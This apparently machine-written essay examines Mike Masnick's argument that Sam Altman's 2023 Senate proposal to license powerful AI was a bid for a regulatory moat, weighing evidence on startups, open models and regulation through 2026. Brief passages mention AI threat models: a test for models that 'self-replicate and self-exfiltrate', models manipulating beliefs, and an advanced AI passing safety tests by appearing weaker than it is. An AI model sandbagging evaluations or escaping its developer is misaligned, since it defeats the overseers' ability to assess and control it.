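# Mike Masnick on Sam Altman's AI licensing proposal and regulatory capture

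## Altman's May 2023 proposal to license powerful AI

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked the United States Senate to create a federal agency to license the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The following week, the technology writer Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* that Altman was in effect asking Congress to protect OpenAI from its competitors. They disagree about what licensing would do to the market and why the head of a leading company would ask for it.

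Masnick started the blog Techdirt in 1997 and still edits it. Its writers cover government policy, technology and legal questions that affect companies' ability to innovate, and have since added civil liberties and consumer rights. According to *Mike Masnick*, a biography from Columbia University's Columbia World Projects, he also founded the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank, and coined the term "Streisand effect" for the way trying to suppress something online can draw more attention to it. By the time of the Senate hearing, he had been writing about how law helps or hinders new companies for a quarter of a century.

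Masnick's charge against Altman uses a few terms from business and economics. An incumbent is a company already established in a market. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers, and a regulatory moat is one that the law creates. One source of such a moat is compliance costs, which are whatever a company spends to meet a rule, including the costs of tests, audits, lawyers and delay. Altman gave some idea of their size when he told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its best model at the time, before releasing it. A company with billions of dollars from Microsoft can afford to wait that long, but a startup with a year's money in the bank may not be able to.

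### The hearing

Altman appeared before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with Blumenthal playing what sounded like his own opening remarks, then revealing that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words.

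The other two witnesses were Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and had signed an open letter that spring asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

Altman got a warmer reception than technology executives usually get from Congress. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that he had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before the hearing. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the session historic because he could not recall representatives of large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Cory Booker of New Jersey thought it was one of the best hearings he had attended in that Congress.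 Afterwards Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article published that week in the newsletter Understanding AI. Regret over social media probably explains some of the warmth, since several senators said that Congress had waited too long to regulate it and should not repeat the mistake.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the Washington Post reporter Will Oremus jokingly wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture if the government simply hands over the keys. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they regulate instead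 of the public. The joke overstates the exchange, since Kennedy was bantering and Altman declined. The senators were also not wholly trusting. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise, and that rules can help big firms get bigger.

### What Altman proposed

Altman proposed licensing cautiously, and he later backed away from it. In his opening statement he said that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing AI models above a threshold of capabilities. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked for "licensing or registration". This is a looser demand, because a company can register a model by telling the government about it, without waiting for permission as it would for a licence.

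Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pushed Altman towards the stronger version of his proposal. Building a nuclear power plant in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Graham asked whether the government should license the tools Altman was creating in the same way. Altman said yes and added that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed that the agency licensing AI should be able to revoke a licence, even if that put a company out of business.

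The fullest statement came a little later, when Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could revoke the licence, and it would make sure that companies complied with safety standards.
2. The government would write those standards around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before a company may deploy it. His example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", in other words copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
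3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit the model and say whether it met the standards, down to its percentage score on a particular question.

The most natural reading is that a company planning a model above the threshold would apply for a licence, run the tests, open the model to the auditors and release it only if it passed. This is a full licensing regime, in which a company may not build or release certain systems without a permit and the government can withdraw the permit. In his written answers to the senators dated 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman compared it with the licences governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

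Marcus supported the idea. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. A developer would have to make a "safety case" showing that the benefits of its system outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would review the case. He also wanted an agency that monitored products after release and could recall them.

### Licensing, disclosure and liability

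Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A company using AI for something risky, such as hiring or lending, would have to assess its effects and test it for bias, but nobody would need permission just to build a model. When Graham asked her whether Congress should create an agency, she said she did not think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

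Much of what she asked for was disclosure. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish certain facts about its product, such as what data it trained the model on and how the model performed in tests, but lets the company keep selling it. Under liability, the company sells what it likes, and people harmed by the product can sue. Hawley preferred liability because, he said, federal agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch. He wanted Congress to give individuals a right to sue AI companies and rely on their lawsuits for enforcement. Marcus thought the courts were too slow, since litigation can last a decade or more. Altman seemed puzzled by Hawley's suggestion, asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI, and said that clearer laws would be good.

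For a company entering the market, licensing differs from disclosure and liability mainly in timing. The company can't earn anything from a model until the agency approves it, whereas under the other two it can start selling and meet the costs as they arise. The worry about incumbents therefore applies more to licensing.

In his written answers, Altman backed registration, disclosure and licensing together for future generations of the most capable models. Oremus nonetheless argued in On the Media that Altman had invited only some kinds of regulation, and had shown no interest in rules on copyrighted training material, revealing the sources of training data, or liability. The transcript largely supports Oremus on the first two. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Altman to commit to not training on musicians' work without their consent, and he talked about creators' rights without making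 the commitment. Marcus repeatedly asked for openness about training data, and Altman never addressed the request. But Oremus overstated Altman's position on liability when he said that Altman did not think AI companies should be liable for harm. Altman told Graham that companies should bear clear responsibility, and in June he proposed dividing responsibility among AI services, the businesses that build on them and the users.

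### The undefined threshold

The proposal depends on a capability threshold, the level of ability above which the rules apply, but Altman did not say where it should be. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would need a section defining what it covered, and asked Altman to try writing that definition. Altman offered two methods. The easier one was to measure compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, and require a licence above a certain figure. He said the figure would have to change, falling as researchers found more efficient algorithms (the same computation would then produce a more capable model). He preferred to list abilities and license any model that had them, though he thought this would be harder.

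Ossoff asked which abilities. Altman wanted to reply later in writing, but when pressed he gave two examples: a model that can persuade or manipulate people into changing their behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

The first example, influencing a person's beliefs, is hard to reconcile with what Altman had said earlier in the hearing. He had told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licensing scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human being's, and not for what models could do at that time. But he had also told Hawley that the ability of these models to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year, and Marcus had cited a not yet published paper on chatbots that changed their users' views. If influencing beliefs is the test, GPT-4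 may already have needed a licence. And when Graham asked about the tools OpenAI was creating, Altman had said yes without limiting his answer to future ones. The senators could have understood his proposal in quite different ways.

The tests were nearly as vague. Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests a model must pass before release, and Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own procedure. A safety board reviewed models likely to have significantly new capabilities. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as refusing a given percentage of outputs in some category of risk. At other times staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had stabilized enough. This described one company's judgement in 2023, and an agency could not have enforced it as a standard.

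It is also unclear when a company would need the licence. Altman spoke of development as well as release, and told Hawley that a model should have to pass safety standards before training, but most of the tests he described need a finished model. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI that she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal, which did not map onto existing laws. The same article raises a more basic objection to testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The people most afraid of advanced AI expect it to be good at deceiving humans, and such a system might pass the test by appearing weaker than it was.

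### Startups, open source and capture

Altman raised the effect on smaller competitors himself, telling Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by small companies, by researchers working at a smaller scale, or in open-source models. Such models are now usually called open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. By contrast, Altman explained in his written testimony that OpenAI shared the weights of its best models only with Microsoft, and that other developers used the models through an online service OpenAI controlled.

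Near the end of the hearing, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favoured an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said American industry might slow down so much that China or somebody else moved ahead, and that the rules might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

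Marcus, who spoke next, was the one who used the words "regulatory capture". He described rules that look like action but change little, except that they "keep out the little players" because only big companies can carry the burden. He added this to Altman's list and said he fully agreed with Altman's remarks. The objection Masnick published a week later was therefore already in the hearing record, partly in Altman's own words.

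Altman qualified his assurances, telling Welch that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules because a small model can also do great harm. When Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman replied that only a small number would have the resources to build leading models. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. When Booker returned to the subject, Altman praised startups that were creating their own models, but he mostly emphasized the businesses that other people were building on top of OpenAI's. Those businesses are OpenAI's customers, and a licensing regime could leave them entirely unrestricted while shutting out anyone who wanted to train a rival to GPT-4.

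### "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman put the exemption in writing with two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), concerns future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It proposes an international authority for these systems, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

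Under the heading "What's not in scope", the three wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including burdens such as licences and audits. They placed the systems of 2023 well below that threshold. In their view, the risks of those systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and society's likely ways of handling them seemed adequate.

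The post makes a clearer promise to small developers than anything Altman said to the Senate. It also sets a much higher threshold. The abilities he had listed for Ossoff were ones models already had or might have within a few years, while the post is about systems with "power beyond any technology yet created".

Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its regulation, took the exemption as proof of bad faith. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), she argued that Altman opposed regulation, since he wanted to exempt nearly everything then in existence, and that he was also asking governments to help OpenAI and its backers keep their hold on the market. The two charges are hard to reconcile for the products of 2023. A threshold above every existing model would have left both GPT-4 and its competitors unregulated, so it would not have protected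 OpenAI from them. A threshold low enough to stop those competitors would probably have brought GPT-4 under the agency too, although OpenAI could have borne the cost more easily. In his written answers a month later, Altman said the open questions still included how to define the models that would need a licence and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

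## Masnick's argument that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors

Masnick's reply to Altman is a short post, and much of it consists of long quotations from Fortune and the New Yorker. Set out as steps, his argument runs like this:

1. New entrants and open models were wearing away the lead of the largest AI companies.
2. Established companies that fear new competitors often welcome regulation.
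3. Large companies can pay compliance costs that small ones can't, so regulation locks in whoever is already ahead.
4. Altman runs a leading company and asked for regulation, so he was probably asking for a moat.

Masnick's argument combines a claim about history, a prediction about what licensing would do, and an inference about what Altman wanted. One of these can be true without the others. Licensing might shut out startups even if Altman sincerely feared advanced AI, and Altman might have wanted protection from competitors that licensing would fail to give him.

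### The April post

Masnick had reached much of his conclusion before Altman proposed anything to the Senate. In his April 2023 Techdirt article *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong*, he responded to people who warned that AI might destroy humanity, including those behind the open letter that Marcus had signed. He gave them some credit for thinking about consequences, which Silicon Valley used to treat as quaint. But he complained that they took little interest in the harm algorithms were already doing, such as when courts lengthened criminal sentences based on software whose inputs nobody knew.

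Masnick also compared the alarm over AI with the reaction to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal information of nearly ninety million Facebook users. Masnick wrote that many of the proposed remedies amounted to telling Facebook to take better care of people's data, when the real solution was to let users control it themselves, and that Facebook, the company at fault, ended up with more power. He expected fear of AI to have the same result, with regulation handing the technology to a few companies that promised to be more responsible than "the riff raff".

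Masnick already had a theory when Altman testified, and the testimony fit it well. That is no reason to reject the theory, but he needs evidence other than that fit to support it.

### The Google memo

Masnick cited his last post of 2022, Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2022), to show that the leaders were losing their advantage. In it, he recalled that people had insisted for years that only Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had the talent and data to lead in AI. Then OpenAI produced the most interesting work of the year, the image generator DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT. Masnick used OpenAI as an example of an upstart in December but treated it as the incumbent in need of protection by May, and he doesn't comment on the change. The two posts are consistent, because a company that has just overtaken bigger rivals has good reason to know how quickly that can happen. Still, OpenAI's success is better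 evidence that newcomers could enter the market than that OpenAI was afraid of them.

His newer evidence was a leaked Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, in the Fortune article that Masnick quotes, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*. Sernau told his colleagues that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, open-source developers were "quietly eating our lunch".

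His account begins in March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had built for researchers. Within weeks, outsiders had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars or less. A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this cheap. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and retraining it normally means adjusting every number. LoRA leaves each table unchanged, trains two much thinner ones, and adds their product to the original. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the thinnest version cuts the numbers to train from nearly 17 million to about 8,000. Sernau concluded that experiments that once took a large research laboratory now needed only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

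Masnick also cited two comparisons with ChatGPT. Researchers at Berkeley spent about $100 training a chatbot called Koala and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. More than half the time, people either preferred Koala or had no preference. In a similar comparison, people chose the Open Assistant project's model 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%.

Masnick concluded from the memo that open-source developers were doing "much, much better" than the big companies. This goes further than Sernau, who thought Google's models still had a slight but shrinking edge in quality. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, later said he disagreed with the memo's conclusions but admitted he hadn't read it in detail, according to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*.

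A bigger difficulty is that most of Sernau's examples concern the cost of adapting a model that somebody else had paid to train. LLaMA came from Meta, one of the four giants on Masnick's list. The makers of Vicuna, another $300 chatbot, trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. This is a form of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sernau did mention that the company Cerebras had trained models from scratch, but it used the design of GPT-3, which was nearly three years old. The memo is good evidence that a company would struggle to keep a lead once others could copy or adapt its work, but weaker evidence that small developers could build the next leading model themselves, which was the kind of project Altman proposed to license.

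### Companies that had asked for regulation

Masnick thought senators such as Durbin were only pretending to be surprised when companies asked for regulation, and he quoted a New Yorker article that gave an earlier example. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to several of these senators that he would accept closer government supervision. One of them, Lindsey Graham, later pressed Altman on nuclear-style licences. Reason's *Mark Zuckerberg, Crony Capitalist* recounts that when Graham asked whether Facebook welcomed regulation, Zuckerberg replied, "If it's the right regulation, then yes."

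The following year, Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, called for "a more active role for governments and regulators". He wanted new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability, and recommended that other countries copy the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law.

Masnick responded at the time with Techdirt's *Mark Zuckerberg To Congress* (2019), which makes nearly the same argument as his later post on Altman. He argued that the GDPR had hurt startups far more than Facebook, which could afford to comply. He also cited FOSTA, a 2018 American law that made websites liable for some content connected with sex trafficking. Facebook had dropped its opposition to the law, and several startups told Masnick they believed its executives had worked out that Facebook could bear the expense and most smaller companies could not. These accounts are competitors'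 suspicions, not evidence of what Facebook's executives had decided.

Zuckerberg's case fits only part of the pattern. Facebook was already enormous when it resisted regulation, so its size can't explain why it changed its mind. Inquirer's *Facebook's Zuckerberg wants 'more active’ gov't role regulating internet* attributed the reversal to growing calls for regulation and an apparent wish to steer the debate. The digital rights group EFF suspected another selfish motive, since a federal privacy law could override stricter state laws. And data portability, which lets people take their data to a rival service, would probably have made Facebook's position less secure.

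An older case supports Masnick's argument better, although he doesn't use it. AT&T accepted regulation that would protect it from competitors that were taking its market. By 1907, independent telephone companies had wired half of the United States, and AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, used that year's annual report to embrace regulated monopoly. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that compared AT&T with Facebook, interprets this as a way to tame and end competition.

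As his other precedent, Masnick says in a single sentence that various cryptocurrency companies had also called for regulation, but he names none of them. He may have been thinking of Sam Bankman-Fried, who courted Washington before his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Sam Altman-Fried Comes to Washington* explicitly compared him with Altman. But a reader commenting on Masnick's post objected that cryptocurrency companies wanted new rules so they could claim the old ones had never clearly applied to them, not to keep anyone out. Bankman-Fried also seems a poor example of using regulation to keep out competitors, since FTX collapsed before he could get whatever he wanted from it.

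Companies do sometimes ask for rules that would hurt their rivals, and the AT&T example shows that the practice is old. Masnick says this happens "frequently", which is harder to establish from two examples. To show that, he would also have to count the large companies that fought regulation while facing the same kind of competition.

### The predicted effect on competition

Masnick again relies on the New Yorker for his prediction that licensing would favour OpenAI. Its writer thought that a licensing agency was "not, on its face, a bad idea" but could be self-serving. Masnick himself never says that the agency might be a good idea. The writer reasoned that OpenAI had built its models without needing anyone's permission, and that a licensing law would make later companies ask for permission before they could catch up.

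The article quotes Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who tweeted that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Delangue had an interest in the matter, because Hugging Face is an AI startup whose business is sharing open models. The article also quotes Marcus's warning to the senators about "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies influence what people believe using data that nobody else can inspect. Marcus was worried about concentrated power too, but he didn't blame licensing for it, and he supported creating a licensing agency.

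Masnick calls the compliance costs "impossible to meet" but gives no figure and doesn't say which tests a startup couldn't afford. In 2019 he had pointed to laws already in force, but in May 2023 there was no bill whose costs he could estimate. He also omits Altman's assurances to the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects. He could have argued that these assurances were worthless, perhaps because thresholds tend to fall or because Altman would not write the law. Without such an argument, step 3 applies to a licensing regime that covers everyone, whereas Altman had said he wanted a narrower one.

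### From effect to motive

Masnick states his conclusion cautiously. He says it is "not hard to read" Altman's testimony as a request for protection from open-source upstarts, and he ends by calling this "more likely" than a wish to benefit humanity. He describes Altman as "very smart and very thoughtful" but doubts whether Altman fully recognizes the policy implications of what he is saying.

That concession weakens the argument, because if Altman didn't understand what licensing would do to competition, he can't have proposed it for that purpose. But he did understand, since he told Welch that the rules might burden smaller companies more than OpenAI. His remark raises a different problem, because Masnick says that Altman would never publicly admit to wanting a moat. If Altman were hiding that motive, he might be expected not to mention the burden on smaller companies. He might also mention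 it to look candid, so the remark is weak evidence either way.

The inference also depends on Altman having shared Sernau's view. Masnick puts the memo and the testimony side by side and leaves readers to connect them. A month later, the technology blogger John Gruber (2023) made the connection explicit, writing that ever since he read the memo, it had seemed clear to him that Altman agreed with it and was therefore devoted to creating a regulatory moat. But Gruber offers no evidence beyond the memo, and an engineer's opinion about Google is not evidence of what Altman thought.

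Altman's testimony is also consistent with motives other than regulatory capture. *On Regulating AI* (Rickard, 2023), a blog post from three days after the hearing, lists genuine concern about an existential threat alongside regulatory capture. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* suggests that a company that expects regulation anyway may as well welcome it and help shape it. Altman could have held all of these motives. His testimony at one hearing isn't enough to distinguish between them, and a better test would be what OpenAI supported and opposed once legislators had written bills.

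Masnick avoided this problem in 2019, when he wrote that even if Facebook was being more foolish than disingenuous, the rules it wanted would hurt everyone else more and lock in its dominance. That argument depends only on the prediction about the rules' effects, so it would have been safer to use against Altman.

Proof of a selfish motive would not show that licensing was a bad policy. A large drug company may be glad that smaller rivals can't afford clinical trials, but the trials still keep dangerous medicines off the market. A self-interested proposal deserves closer inspection, which is roughly what Masnick asks for when he says people should look at such requests "a little skeptically".

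### The danger that licensing was meant to address

Masnick accepts that somebody should consider what might go wrong with AI and that some rules may be necessary, but he doesn't say which. In April he had quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, who wanted more transparency about training data and capabilities, or laws on where and when people can use language models. These proposals are closer to what Montgomery asked for than to a licence.

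But Masnick never examines the case for catastrophic risk, which was Altman's stated reason for the agency. In May he calls it "fanciful stories". A reader had already complained under the April post that Masnick ridiculed people who expected disaster without explaining their reasons. The omission matters because the size of the danger determines how much lost competition would be worth accepting. A market with fewer companies might be acceptable if advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon, but not otherwise.

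The first step in Masnick's argument gives some support to the other side. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, was unconvinced by Sernau's memo, but in *AI #11* he wrote that if it were right, "we live in a highly doomed world". If anyone with a laptop can soon run and modify a dangerous model, nobody can supervise everyone who does. Mowshowitz was frightened by the same spread of cheap open models that made Masnick optimistic.

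### A free-market version of the objection

Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro, of the Foundation for Economic Education, later made the same charge against Altman in an article for Econlib. They frame it in terms of rents, the profits a company earns because competitors are kept out rather than because its product is better. In their account, OpenAI could protect its profits by constantly improving ChatGPT or by getting the government to reduce the number of firms entering the market. Following the economist Don Lavoie, they treat regulation in general as a milder form of central planning, which established firms use to escape competition. Masnick's criticism is less sweeping, since he allows that some rules may be justified.

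Crombie and Nicastro also describe a different market. Masnick relies on Sernau's $100 chatbots, but they say OpenAI needed tens of thousands of chips at about $40,000 each, or hundreds of millions of dollars in total. They think this already makes entry difficult and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". The two accounts are hard to combine. A company that can raise hundreds of millions for chips can probably also pay for auditors and lawyers, while a hobbyist with $300 would probably fall below any threshold of the kind Altman described. Licensing would most likely shut out the companies in between, which might find the money to train a powerful model but could not wait months for permission to sell it.

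## Whether licensing would keep out startups and open models

Masnick's prediction rests on the fact that the same licensing cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, as an invented example, that a licence costs every company $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 50% for one that brings in $10 million, and the smaller company would probably give up.

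If the law covers only models above a capability threshold, and the small company's models fall below it, the small company pays nothing while the large one still pays $5 million. The rule then slightly favours the small company, until it wants to build a model that crosses the threshold. If its revenue has grown to $40 million by then, the licence would cost 12.5% of that, and the new model would be worth building only if it earned at least $5 million a year more than a weaker, unlicensed one. At $200 million in revenue, the share falls to 2.5%, which many companies could afford. So the threshold delays the barrier until a startup begins to compete with the leaders.

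The example leaves out the cost of waiting, which falls on the leaders too. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this point in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He wrote that a laboratory recovers much of the cost of training a leading model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait uses up about a sixth of it.

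### Where to put the threshold

The best case for a high threshold rests on how AI companies compete. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such companies, which Goldstein and Salib call fast followers, often give their models away and limit what the leaders can charge. If the threshold were always set at the level of the most advanced models, fast followers would never need a licence.

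But that would make little sense for a safety agency. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so can an equivalent model that a follower later releases for free. An agency that takes this risk seriously has to set the threshold where the danger begins, and followers will then reach it about six months after the leaders. Exempting them would protect competition but leave dangerous models unlicensed.

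Basing licences on something easier to measure than danger doesn't solve this. A falling limit on computing power, which Altman had suggested, would catch smaller and smaller projects. A fixed limit would miss more and more models, because small ones keep matching the performance of larger ones, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They also discuss a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required licences only from dominant platforms, defined by their users and sales. Startups would not have needed a licence under that bill. But a test of market size could have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT and set off the debate.

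Even with a well-placed threshold, somebody has to write the tests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. These companies could steer an agency towards tests that their own models already pass. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, a point that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes about capture in general. It might begin with something like Altman's written answer to Kennedy, which described OpenAI's own procedure.

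Open-weight models face a further problem besides cost. If an agency revoked OpenAI's licence, OpenAI could comply by switching off its online service, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that it also can't update those copies or make people keep the safeguards. They give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety certifications that developers of the most capable open models could not have provided, however much they spent. An agency that can't undo a release has good reason to refuse permission in the first place, so licensing could amount to a ban on open models above the threshold.

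### Evidence from other industries

The classic version of Masnick's worry is in the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can forbid new competitors from entering a market, which a private company can't do by itself. Companies organize to get favourable rules because they have a lot to gain, while each consumer loses too little to fight back. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the costs of government approval much more easily than startups. Stigler's theory explains why an industry might want a licence, but it can't be used to predict how many AI startups a particular licence would exclude.

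Researchers have measured some effects of the GDPR, the European privacy law that Masnick had cited against Facebook in 2019. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. They repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

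Enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May 2018. A week later, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors and were more likely to keep the largest ones. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook increased their share. These overall effects had disappeared by the end of the year. But among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year.

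This partly supports Masnick. The law helped the two giants, but across the whole market the effect lasted only months. The early figures are more reliable than the later ones, because Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group and vendor use was already growing before the law. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, so it's hard to know what strict enforcement would have done. Vendors could also go on selling without anyone's permission, so the GDPR isn't a licence.

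The reason small companies lose out may matter more for AI than the percentages. In the invented example, the small company fails because it can't pay for compliance. In the GDPR study, websites dropped small vendors, perhaps because a large vendor offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Exempting small vendors from the rule might not have saved them, because the websites were worried about breaking the law themselves.

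Medicine is closer to what Altman proposed, and Marcus had used the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his model for an AI agency. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.141 billion, and a study of new medical devices that found meaningful competition only from companies already in the market. They conclude that AI licensing could be prohibitively expensive for smaller developers and would probably burden them more than disclosure or registration would. The drug figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures research and development costs, many of which a company would incur anyway to find out whether its drug worked. It also covers only 63 of the 355 products approved between 2009 and 2018.

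The same article also contains contrary evidence. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, including 221 in 2023, up from 64 in 2018. Requiring permission to sell evidently didn't stop that market from growing, although the total doesn't show how many of the makers were new companies. Most of these devices do one narrow job, which makes them easier to test than a general chatbot. But the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and a leading AI model that waited that long would be out of date when it went on sale.

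### The federal interventions of 2026

In 2026 the United States government began to influence which models companies could release, although Congress had passed no licensing law. That spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no published threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but doing so risked worsening its already poor relations with the administration. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

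On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release. A Hoover Institution paper and Gao (高, 2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, both point out that the order expressly ruled out its use as authority for mandatory licensing. But the government soon acted more forcefully. In mid-June, Gao writes, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. At the end of the month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, some of whom officials approved individually.

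The White House briefed companies on the finished review framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. A company can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The framework excludes open models and would probably also exclude companies with less advanced systems.

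The review may not be voluntary in practice. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought skipping it would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. If Thierer is right, the framework is the closest thing to Altman's proposal that the United States has tried, though it still does not require companies to hold a permit.

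### Who bore the costs

Most of the visible burden fell on the leading closed laboratories. Anthropic temporarily lost the use of its two best products, and OpenAI had to launch GPT-5.6 to a handful of customers. Ramkumar expected the August framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. This is close to the opposite of what Masnick predicted in 2023, because the rules burdened the leading companies and left those behind them free to catch up. If a company is six months behind a rival and the rival waits 30 days to release its model, the gap in the market shrinks to five months. The exception is a company that relies on distillation, which has to wait for the release too.

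Smaller companies were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know the rules. Semafor reported that the White House had said it wouldn't publish the framework and had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions, as Stan (2026) discusses in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies that had read the rules could plan around them, but the invented company with $40 million in revenue would have no way to tell whether its next model was above the threshold.

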